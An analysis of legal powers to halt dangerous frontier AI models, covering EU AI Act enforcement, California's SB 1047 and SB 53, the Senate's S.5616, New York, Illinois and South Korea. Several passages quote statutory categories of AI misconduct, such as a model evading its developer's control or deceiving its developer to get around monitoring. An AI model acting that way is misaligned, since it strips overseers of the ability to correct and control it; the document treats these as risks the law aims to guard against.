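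A 2026 amendment to the Act strengthens this case. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, distinguishes two ways for the AI Office to seek information about certain AI systems. A company does not have to answer a "simple request", but it can be fined for supplying incomplete information in response to a decision. A request under Article 93 is closer to a decision, because refusing it can lead to a fine.

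In effect, then, a request under Article 93 is an order, but one that the Commission can enforce only with fines.

### If the provider pays and continues

If a developer refuses to withdraw a model, pays the fine and keeps serving European customers, the Commission could probably fine it again for the period after the first decision. But before each fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply, which takes time.

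Daily penalties would put more pressure on the company. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in a sentence on how to calculate amounts, but no provision gives the Commission power to impose one on a model's provider. EU institutions need a clear legal basis for a penalty, so this passing reference is unlikely to be enough. Article 93 also does not let the Commission cut off the model directly or instruct cloud companies, app stores or internet providers to do so.

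The Act gives stronger powers over AI systems, the finished products built on models, than over the models themselves. National authorities supervise most systems under Article 79. The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems that a company builds on its own model. Article 75c, in ai-act-law.eu's text, lets the Office penalise those companies.

| | General-purpose models | Systems built on the same company's model | Most other AI systems |
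|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Commission | AI Office | National authority |
| Main provisions | Articles 93 and 101 | Articles 75a to 75c | Article 79 |
| Finding | Measure is necessary and appropriate; mitigation also needs a serious concern after an evaluation | Company doesn't comply with the Act | System presents a risk and doesn't comply |
| Time to comply | Not stated | A reasonable period set in the decision | At most 15 working days |
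| If the company refuses | Fine | Fine, daily penalties, and the prohibition and recall powers of a market surveillance authority | Authority itself prohibits, restricts, withdraws or recalls the system |

The daily penalty can reach 5% of a company's average daily turnover. At that rate, the total would exceed a one-off fine of 3% of annual turnover after 219 days and keep growing. The AI Office also has the powers that the EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, gives to product inspectors. These include having internet companies restrict access to a website as a last resort against a serious risk.

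Under Article 79, a national authority that bans a system because the company failed to correct it must also notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns one of the Act's prohibited practices. If nobody objects, the Act treats the measure as justified.

The AI Office might therefore try to stop a dangerous model by acting against the chatbot built on it. OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models underneath, so ChatGPT falls within the Office's new powers. But the Office would have to find that ChatGPT breaches a rule for AI systems, such as the new prohibition on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. A model's ability to help with a weapon doesn't by itself breach those rules. Even if the Office successfully ordered action against ChatGPT, other companies could still use the model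 through OpenAI's programming interface.

The Omnibus also made the rules on commitments more precise. Article 75b lets the AI Office make a company's commitments binding and reopen the case if the facts change, the company breaks its commitments, or the information it provided was misleading. Article 75c makes breaking a binding commitment punishable by a fine.

### Withdrawing and recalling a model

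Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so the natural solution is to apply those definitions to models by analogy. To withdraw a model, the provider would stop accepting new European customers for its API, stop supplying the model to European cloud platforms for resale, and remove its download page for European users. To recall it, the provider would also end existing customers' access and ask companies that hold the weights to return or delete them.

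The analogy leaves three problems, the first of which is who must receive the recall. Article 3 defines a recall as applying to a system made available to "deployers", the organisations that use it. But a model often goes first to another developer, which builds it into a product and sells that to deployers. For example, a bank might use a customer service assistant from a software firm that builds on an OpenAI model. If OpenAI recalled the model, it could cut off the software firm's access, and the bank's assistant would then stop working or need a different model. But Article 93 lets the Commission make its request only to the model's provider, so it couldn't use that request to instruct the software firm or the bank.

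Modified models cause the second problem. According to the Commission's questions and answers, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new one. If a company did this with its own copy of the weights, a recall of the original might not cover its version. The Commission might have to send a separate request to each such company, and would have to establish in each case that the measure was necessary.

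The third problem is how much a recall must achieve. Article 3 defines recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" the return or disabling of a system. A provider that cut off all its customers and demanded that every licensed copy be deleted could therefore argue that it had complied, even if some copies survived. That reading matters most for models whose weights anyone can download.

Withdrawal from the EU market would leave the model available elsewhere. In 2023, for example, OpenAI blocked its service in Italy but kept it running in other countries. Neither definition requires the provider to destroy the weights or stop using the model internally.

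### Hearings, urgent measures and the courts

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the provider how to challenge it and normally allow at least 10 working days for a response before taking the measure. In an urgent case concerning health, safety or certain other public interests, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission could therefore probably request an emergency restriction without a prior hearing, though the provider could still refuse and risk the fine.

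A true interim measure would bind a company while the Commission was still investigating. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 provides one for models, although EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, both give the Commission that power. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, nevertheless allows interim orders, including orders to keep a model off the market. It cites as its legal basis only two provisions, which let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A company could make what looks like a strong argument that the Commission can't create a new power through rules of procedure.

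A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Article 101 doesn't mention challenges to measures requested under Article 93, so the general rules in the EU treaties would apply. The provider would have two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the request. The court hears such cases only against acts with binding legal effects. If the Commission argued that its request wasn't binding, the provider might have to refuse it and wait for a fine before a court would hear the case. That argument is weak, because the Commission can fine a provider for refusing.

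Going to court doesn't pause the measure. The company would have to ask the judges to suspend it, and show both that its case had some merit and that waiting for judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. Lost revenue alone rarely meets that test, because the company can usually recover money later.

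## The 2024 bills: California's SB 1047 and the Senate's AI Safety Review Office

In 2024, American legislators proposed two bills with different ways to stop a dangerous model, but neither became law. California's SB 1047 would have let the state's Attorney General sue a developer that broke safety rules. S.5616, in the US Senate, would have let a federal office block a model's release.

### Which models SB 1047 covered

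Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the final version the next day by 30 to 9. The enrolled text, which went to the governor, is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Until 2027, it covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did that fine-tuning became the new model's developer, with a developer's duties.

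From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen with inflation. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, and at that rate a $100 million training run would have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The cost condition could therefore have been the stricter one from the start, and as computing became cheaper it would have excluded larger and larger models unless the Legislature amended the law.

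SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

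### The duty to be able to shut down

SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as stopping all of the following:

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model that the developer controls;
- every "covered model derivative" that the developer controls.

SB 1047's definition of derivatives included exact copies, modified copies and copies combined with other software. Read literally, it left out copies whose fine-tuning cost less than $10 million, which could include a developer's own chatbot. This was probably a drafting error, and a court might have treated such a copy as the covered model itself. A full shutdown required the model to stop operating but did not require the developer to delete the weights.

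Before it began to train a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly". The duty also applied to models that a company kept for its own use, because the definition of a full shutdown depended on the developer's control of the model, not on its release.

The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could request the full version. The developer chose its own triggers for a shutdown but had to follow the protocol as written. A developer that promised to shut down a model if its weights were stolen, and then kept it running after a theft, would have broken the law.

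The bill required a developer to consider, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. If a power company used the model to help balance its grid, for example, the developer might have moved that customer to an older model first or kept one copy running for a few more hours. The bill gave no guidance on how to weigh such a disruption against the danger from the model, so a reluctant developer could also have used the clause to argue for delay.

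Cloud companies also needed procedures to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran models, if that customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The duty applied to clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full theoretical speed. The cloud company would therefore have the means to stop a model whose developer could not or would not do so, but no provision specified when it should act.

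### Only a court could have ordered it

Under SB 1047, no official could have ordered a developer to use its shutdown capability. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance, but neither body could have issued an order about a particular model. The Attorney General would have had to sue over a violation and persuade a judge.

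The grounds for a lawsuit were broad. Under Section 22603(c), a developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Nor could the developer use such a model itself, except for training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. The Attorney General could probably have sued a developer that kept serving a released model after it turned out to be dangerous, or that used a dangerous unreleased model to write its software, even if the company's paperwork was in order.

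Training would have been harder to stop because Section 22603(c) exempted it. To halt a training run, the Attorney General would have needed another violation, such as a missing shutdown capability or weak protection against theft.

| Remedy | What the Attorney General had to show | Amount or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A violation | Set by the court; could include taking the model offline |
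| Civil penalty on a developer | A violation from 2026 onwards that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, 30% for later ones |
| Civil penalty on a cloud company | A violation | Up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations |
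| Damages | A violation and, in practice, a loss to compensate | The court decides; punitive damages also possible |

SB 1047's penalties were modest for the largest developers. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, the maximum for a first violation was $100 million, far below the €9 billion that Alphabet could face under the EU AI Act. The bill's main means of stopping a model was an injunction. A company that ignored an injunction would have been in contempt of court, which can lead to further fines and jail.

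The bill did not require harm for an injunction, so the Attorney General could have sought one before anyone was hurt, but would have had difficulty finding out in time. Developers would have had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Incidents included the escape of a model's weights, or a model acting on its own, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But the first compliance statement, which contained the developer's assessment of the harm its model could do, would not have been due until 30 days after the model's release or its first internal use beyond testing.

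### How the amendments changed enforcement

The February version of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, inside the California Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, issued safety guidance and advised the Attorney General on violations. It would have had no power to order a shutdown. Its most closely related duty was to describe the kinds of AI event that might justify a state of emergency and the actions the Governor could order in response.

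In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to let the division adjust the compute thresholds and accredit auditors. It also placed the division under a five-member board because, according to its analysis (2024), an agency able to decide both who was covered and how strictly to enforce the rules needed supervision. Wiener accepted the amendments, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing. By the end of August, the Legislature had removed the division, enlarged the board to nine members, directed compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General, and dropped the guidance on emergencies.

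The conditions for enforcement changed even more. Under the February version, a court could impose a civil penalty for any violation, but it could grant an injunction or order the deletion of a model's weights "only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The enrolled bill reversed this by requiring harm or an imminent threat for the penalty on developers, but only a violation for an injunction.

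Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, reported that the August amendments adopted several of Anthropic's recommendations, including looser liability. It also said that the Attorney General could now seek an injunction only after a catastrophic event, but the enrolled text contains no such limit. The amendments protected a careless developer from the compute-based penalty if its model had hurt no one and posed no imminent threat, but the state could still ask a judge to take the model offline.

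SB 1047 also lost two of its strongest provisions between February and August. One expressly allowed courts to order a full shutdown or the deletion of weights. Courts might still have ordered either under a general clause on "any other relief", but a developer could have disputed that, particularly for deletion, which is irreversible. The other provision barred a developer from starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone would use it to cause a critical harm, or that it would cause one by itself.

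As introduced, SB 1047 required developers to decide before training a model whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. Opponents called this circular, and a coalition of industry groups objected that a company can't test a model before it exists. The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered in its April 2024 analysis that developers who couldn't rule out such capabilities could still train the model if they first put safeguards in place. The bill's text supported that reading, but the committee conceded that most developers would probably be unable to rule them out. The Assembly committee then removed the exemption for developers who could, and applied the safety duties to every covered model.

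### The dispute over downloaded copies

The February definition of a full shutdown covered all copies and derivatives on any computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". If "a person" meant anyone, the developer of an open model would have needed a way to stop it on a stranger's laptop. The Senate committee's analysis did little to rule out this reading, calling the requirement a "kill switch" and describing it as the ability to stop all copies and derivatives on all computers and storage devices.

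Even if a developer built a remote shutdown mechanism into an open model's software, users could remove it or run the weights with other software. Read strictly, the shutdown requirement would therefore have made it unlawful to train a covered model for open release.

By June, the bill limited the duty to computers held by the original developer or a cloud operator. It also excluded models licensed on standard terms that users accept without negotiation, as open models usually are. The California Chamber of Commerce still objected, calling the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and arguing that developers might be liable for uses they couldn't foresee or block. It said liability should fall on the user who intended the harm.

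The Assembly committee replaced this wording with a simpler list, which limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled. An exact copy counted as a derivative, so the duty did not cover downloaded copies outside the developer's control. The committee explained that a company could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, without changing the model itself. It wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. The June list still referred to "a covered model" without mentioning control, but the enrolled bill added that limit.

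The amendment resolved the dispute over shutdown, but not the wider one over liability. Before release, a developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from its model and the model's derivatives, which included many versions that other people might make. The Assembly committee doubted that developers could meet this duty. It noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (small pieces of text). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4's training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet the original developer remained responsible until someone else's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee's remedy was to let regulators adjust this threshold from 2027.

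Open-source developers therefore had good reason to worry about liability even after the shutdown amendment. Because the shutdown duty did not cover downloaded copies, the bill's main protection against a dangerous open model was the ban on releasing it, and the developer initially decided whether that ban applied.

News reports did not always distinguish between controlled and downloaded copies. Michigan Public (2024) wrote that companies would have to enable a "kill switch" for AI that people misused or that "went rogue". The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), correctly reported that the duty covered only models that the companies directly controlled.

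### Newsom's veto

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

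Newsom did not mention the shutdown duty, the Attorney General's lawsuits or open models in his veto message. The shutdown duty was one of the "stringent standards" he thought too broad, but other parts of the message are consistent with it. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, called for safety protocols and clear, enforceable consequences for "bad actors", and rejected the claim that California should leave national security risks to the federal government. Judging by his stated reasons, he could have accepted a bill with the same shutdown duty and a better way of choosing which models to cover.

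Governor Newsom's criticism of the threshold was partly right. Regulators could have lowered the number of training operations from 2027, but models that cost less than $100 million to train would have stayed outside the law however dangerous they became. That is a reason to cover more models, but it doesn't explain why the state should leave the largest ones unregulated. His alternative, a test based on sensitive data or critical decisions, suits software that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, but it fits poorly with the harms in the bill. A general chatbot that helped someone make a nerve agent might meet none of his criteria.

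After the veto, Newsom turned to researchers for new proposals. Fortune (2024) reported that they would include the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a vocal opponent of SB 1047 whose start-up had raised $230 million. Senator Wiener complained in a statement that developers of extremely powerful technology still faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". A year later, Newsom signed a narrower Wiener bill, SB 53. The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 revived the idea of a legal duty to be able to shut models down, this time at federal level.

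### The Senate's proposed AI Safety Review Office

On 19 December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) in the US Senate. His co-sponsors, Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan, included both Republicans and Democrats. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by a new under secretary with experience in national security. Eight other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, would each have lent it staff. The bill would have authorised $50 million for the office.

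S.5616 used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 1047 but had no cost condition. It covered general-purpose models and those designed to produce outputs on biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or cyber capabilities. The definition applied only to models "accessible to users in the United States", although a model awaiting its first release is normally not accessible to users. A court would probably have read this to include models that a developer was about to offer there, since the review would otherwise have had little purpose.

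According to the full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, a developer had to do the following before release:

- test the model with an evaluation that the office had designed;
- send the office the results, along with written notice that it wanted to deploy the model;
- follow the office's standards for red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to make a model misbehave;
- meet federal cybersecurity standards for protecting its weights, and report on how it had done so.

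The evaluation would have measured how much the model increased a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. A model that repeated information available in any library would have added little, while one that guided a beginner past the hard steps would have added a lot. The office could not have required tests for any other risk, so it probably could not have blocked a model merely for resisting its operators' instructions, though it could have blocked one that was good at hacking.

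The under secretary could open a review after receiving the notice, and had to finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice. If the review found that the developer had not sufficiently mitigated one of the listed risks to national security, the under secretary could prohibit deployment. The office had to notify the developer within five days of completing the review, explain the decision and give technical feedback.

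A developer could have improved its safeguards and asked for another review, which the office would have had to complete within 90 days. The developer could also have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have had 90 days to confirm or change the decision. Trying both in turn could have taken about 280 days from the first notice, not counting the developer's own preparation time. The bill contained no special route to court, so the developer would have had to rely on general administrative law to challenge the decision there.

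Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to 10 years in prison. A company that failed to comply with any requirement would have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could have enforced the act in federal court.

S.5616 did not expressly require a developer to wait for the outcome of a review, although that requirement is the most important feature of an approval system. The bill required testing and notice before release, and separately banned the deployment of a model that the under secretary had already prohibited. A company might have given notice on Monday, released the model on Tuesday and argued that it had complied. A company that published weights before a decision would still have taken a large legal risk, and the Secretary of Commerce could have closed the gap with regulations on timing.

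The bill had almost no chance of passing. Romney introduced it 15 days before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and bills that have not passed by the end of a Congress expire. Romney left the Senate at the same time.

### A gate before release or a lawsuit after a violation

| | SB 1047 | S.5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | A judge, at the Attorney General's request | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety |
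| Required finding | A violation of the act | Insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security |
| Activities covered | Training, internal use and release | Release |
| Duration | Set by the court | No expiry date; the developer could seek another review |
| Penalty for defiance | Contempt of court | Prison, daily fines |
| Challenge | In court, before and after an order | Another review, or an appeal to the Secretary |

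If a company's tests showed that a new model helped beginners grow a dangerous virus, S.5616 would have required the company to send those results to the government before release, and the office could have refused permission until the company repaired the safeguards. SB 1047 would have left the company to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. If the company released the model, the Attorney General might have learned of the results a month later, and would then have had to prepare a case while people used the model.

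That delay could be decisive for open models, because an injunction can't retrieve downloaded copies. Of the two approaches, only review before release could reliably stop a dangerous open model from spreading, provided the developer has to wait for the result.

A lawsuit works better than a review before deployment when a danger appears after release. If users had discovered how to get past a model's safeguards three months after release, the Attorney General could have sued under SB 1047 to make the developer suspend the model. The office proposed in S.5616 could have opened a review only after a notice of planned deployment or a request to reconsider a refusal. It could not have suspended or recalled a model it had already allowed to be deployed. It also could not have stopped a company from using a dangerous model internally, because the bill defined deployment as giving access outside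 the developer's custody.

Mistakes also do different harm under the two approaches. An office that reviews models before release can delay a harmless one for months, which hurts its developer and would-be users. A lawsuit normally leaves the model available in the meantime, whether it is harmless or dangerous. The case for review before release is therefore strongest where the harm would be large and irreversible, as with published weights that could help someone make a biological weapon. For a model that stays on its developer's computers, a quick injunction could prevent much of the harm without delaying every new release for review.

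## Laws that passed: California, New York, Illinois and South Korea

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but gives the state no express power to stop a model. New York and Illinois then adopted similar laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets a ministry order a company to correct or stop a violation, but the maximum fine for refusing is about $20,000.

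### California: published promises and fines

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Most duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

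A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
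- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it responds to incidents. SB 53 doesn't set a standard for any of these, and it omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

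When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

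The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would normally not have to report a theft that had not yet hurt anyone. One category doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

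The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports and may forward them to the Governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. It can't order the developer to do anything. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a misleading statement about risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. A company with revenue just above the threshold would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue for one violation, though the law leaves open whether each day counts as a separate violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones have duties under SB 53 but face no fine for ignoring them. The law provides for injunctions only to protect employees who report dangers.

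SB 53 comes closest to a stop rule by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company commits in its framework to suspending any model that tests show can help beginners grow a dangerous virus, it must do so or risk a fine. A company that promises only to "consider further safeguards" commits itself to very little. Companies can also change their frameworks, and have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and justify it. A company might therefore drop an inconvenient promise, release the model and justify the change afterwards. The Attorney General could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes a new one, but the text doesn't settle this.

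Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 were stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the final bill "very light-touch" and lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators removed yearly independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covered. None of the listed changes removed a power to stop a model.

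### New York: the ban on deploying dangerous models

New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), that prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

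The bill defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Like SB 1047, it could therefore have applied to a model the developer never released.

The Attorney General would have enforced the ban by asking a court for an injunction, a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or both. The Attorney General could have sued before anyone was hurt, but would have needed to show that the risk was unreasonable, a term the bill did not define. Judges would probably have borrowed from negligence law and weighed the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it.

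The bill made it somewhat easier for the state to get evidence. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and had to show officials their safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. But they didn't have to submit test results before release, as was also the case under SB 1047.

Misuse would have been the hardest case to prove. If another person inflicted the harm, the bill attributed it to the developer only if three conditions were met: the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. For example, if a chatbot with 100 million users could help one of them make a nerve agent, it is easy to foresee that someone might try, but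 the developer could argue that it isn't probable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), on 27 March 2026.

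| Point | As first passed | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developer must have appropriate safeguards and may not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer must publish a framework and follow it |
| Injunction | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Include theft of weights or failed controls, if these demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | Mostly those that cause death or injury |
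| Reports go to | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The bill was signed in December and its original start date fell in March, so the ban was formally in force for a few weeks at most, if at all. Hochul's objection had some merit, because a company couldn't have known in advance what a judge would count as a violation. But the amendments removed the safety standard rather than clarifying it, and left each developer to write its own.

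They also added a rule that, from 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The rule covers training and internal use as well as release. But the statement consists mainly of the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and the act doesn't say that the office may reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. The office can also issue regulations requiring more reporting and publication, which could give it better information but probably not the power to suspend a model.

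### Illinois: outside audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies its definition of catastrophic risk from California, and its disclosure statement and maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million from New York. Only the Attorney General can sue for those penalties, and the act provides no injunction or other power to stop a model.

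The act's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and what it should improve. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

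An audit would make it much harder for a company to ignore its framework without being noticed. But the auditor checks compliance with the act's framework and disclosure rules, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer follows a weak framework exactly. The act also doesn't let anyone order the company to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

Incident reporting and the disclosure statement start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. Neither Illinois nor New York could therefore have enforced its new duties in 2026. California could have, but incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public has little way to judge how often it had reason to. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of the reports every year from 1 January 2027.

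### What an attorney general could still ask a court for

All three state laws preserve remedies under existing law. An attorney general who wanted to stop a model could therefore use general statutes on business conduct or public nuisance law.

California's Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions against "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice that breaks another statute can count as unlawful, so a breach of SB 53 might support an injunction even though SB 53 itself provides only a fine. New York's Executive Law similarly allows injunctions against repeated or persistent illegality in business. A developer would object that legislators chose fines as the remedy and, in New York, deleted an injunction clause. The state could reasonably respond by citing the provisions that preserve other remedies, but it is uncertain which side would win.

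Even a successful suit of this kind would usually lead to an order to comply with the statute, such as by publishing a missing report. A judge could most easily order a company to suspend a model if the company's own framework required it, because the court could then enforce what the company had promised.

Illinois's consumer fraud statute also allows injunctions against unfair or deceptive practices. Deception is the easiest claim to bring against an AI company, because the state can compare what the company told customers with what it did. But the remedy tends to be mild. In 2024, the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised hospital patients' records, over claims about the software's accuracy. The company agreed to better disclosures and could keep selling the product. A developer that openly admitted its model's dangers would be harder to accuse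 of deception, so the state would have to argue that releasing the model was unfair. That standard is vaguer and was developed mainly for harm to consumers, whereas the victims of a weapon built with the model's help may never have used the model.

Public nuisance law fits that harm better. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. But courts disagree on how far this applies to products:

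- In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead hazards from older homes, because they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing its dangers.
- In 2004, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's nuisance suit against gun makers and sellers, partly because the harm depended on crimes by other people.
- In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, and declined to extend nuisance law to the making and marketing of lawful products.

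A model that could help a future attacker resembles the guns in the Illinois case, since the harm would again depend on someone else's crime. California's lead paint decision would help a state that could show the developer knew of the danger and marketed the model anyway. But lead paint had already poisoned children, whereas the evidence against a model might be only test results. Courts can forbid a threatened nuisance, but they want strong evidence that the harm is likely. Developers might also argue that a model's answers are protected speech, and the law on that question is unsettled.

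This route is therefore most likely to succeed against a company that has broken its published promises or whose model has already hurt people. A state would have a weak case against a company that had been candid about the danger and whose model had not yet caused harm.

### South Korea: an order with a small fine

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes it as modelled on the EU AI Act but less strict. The act covers much more than frontier models. It requires companies to label AI-generated content, for example, and sets rules for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and medical devices.

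Article 32 also requires operators of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life cycle. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists the criteria for coverage as training above 10^26 operations, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, so heavy use of computing in training isn't enough on its own.

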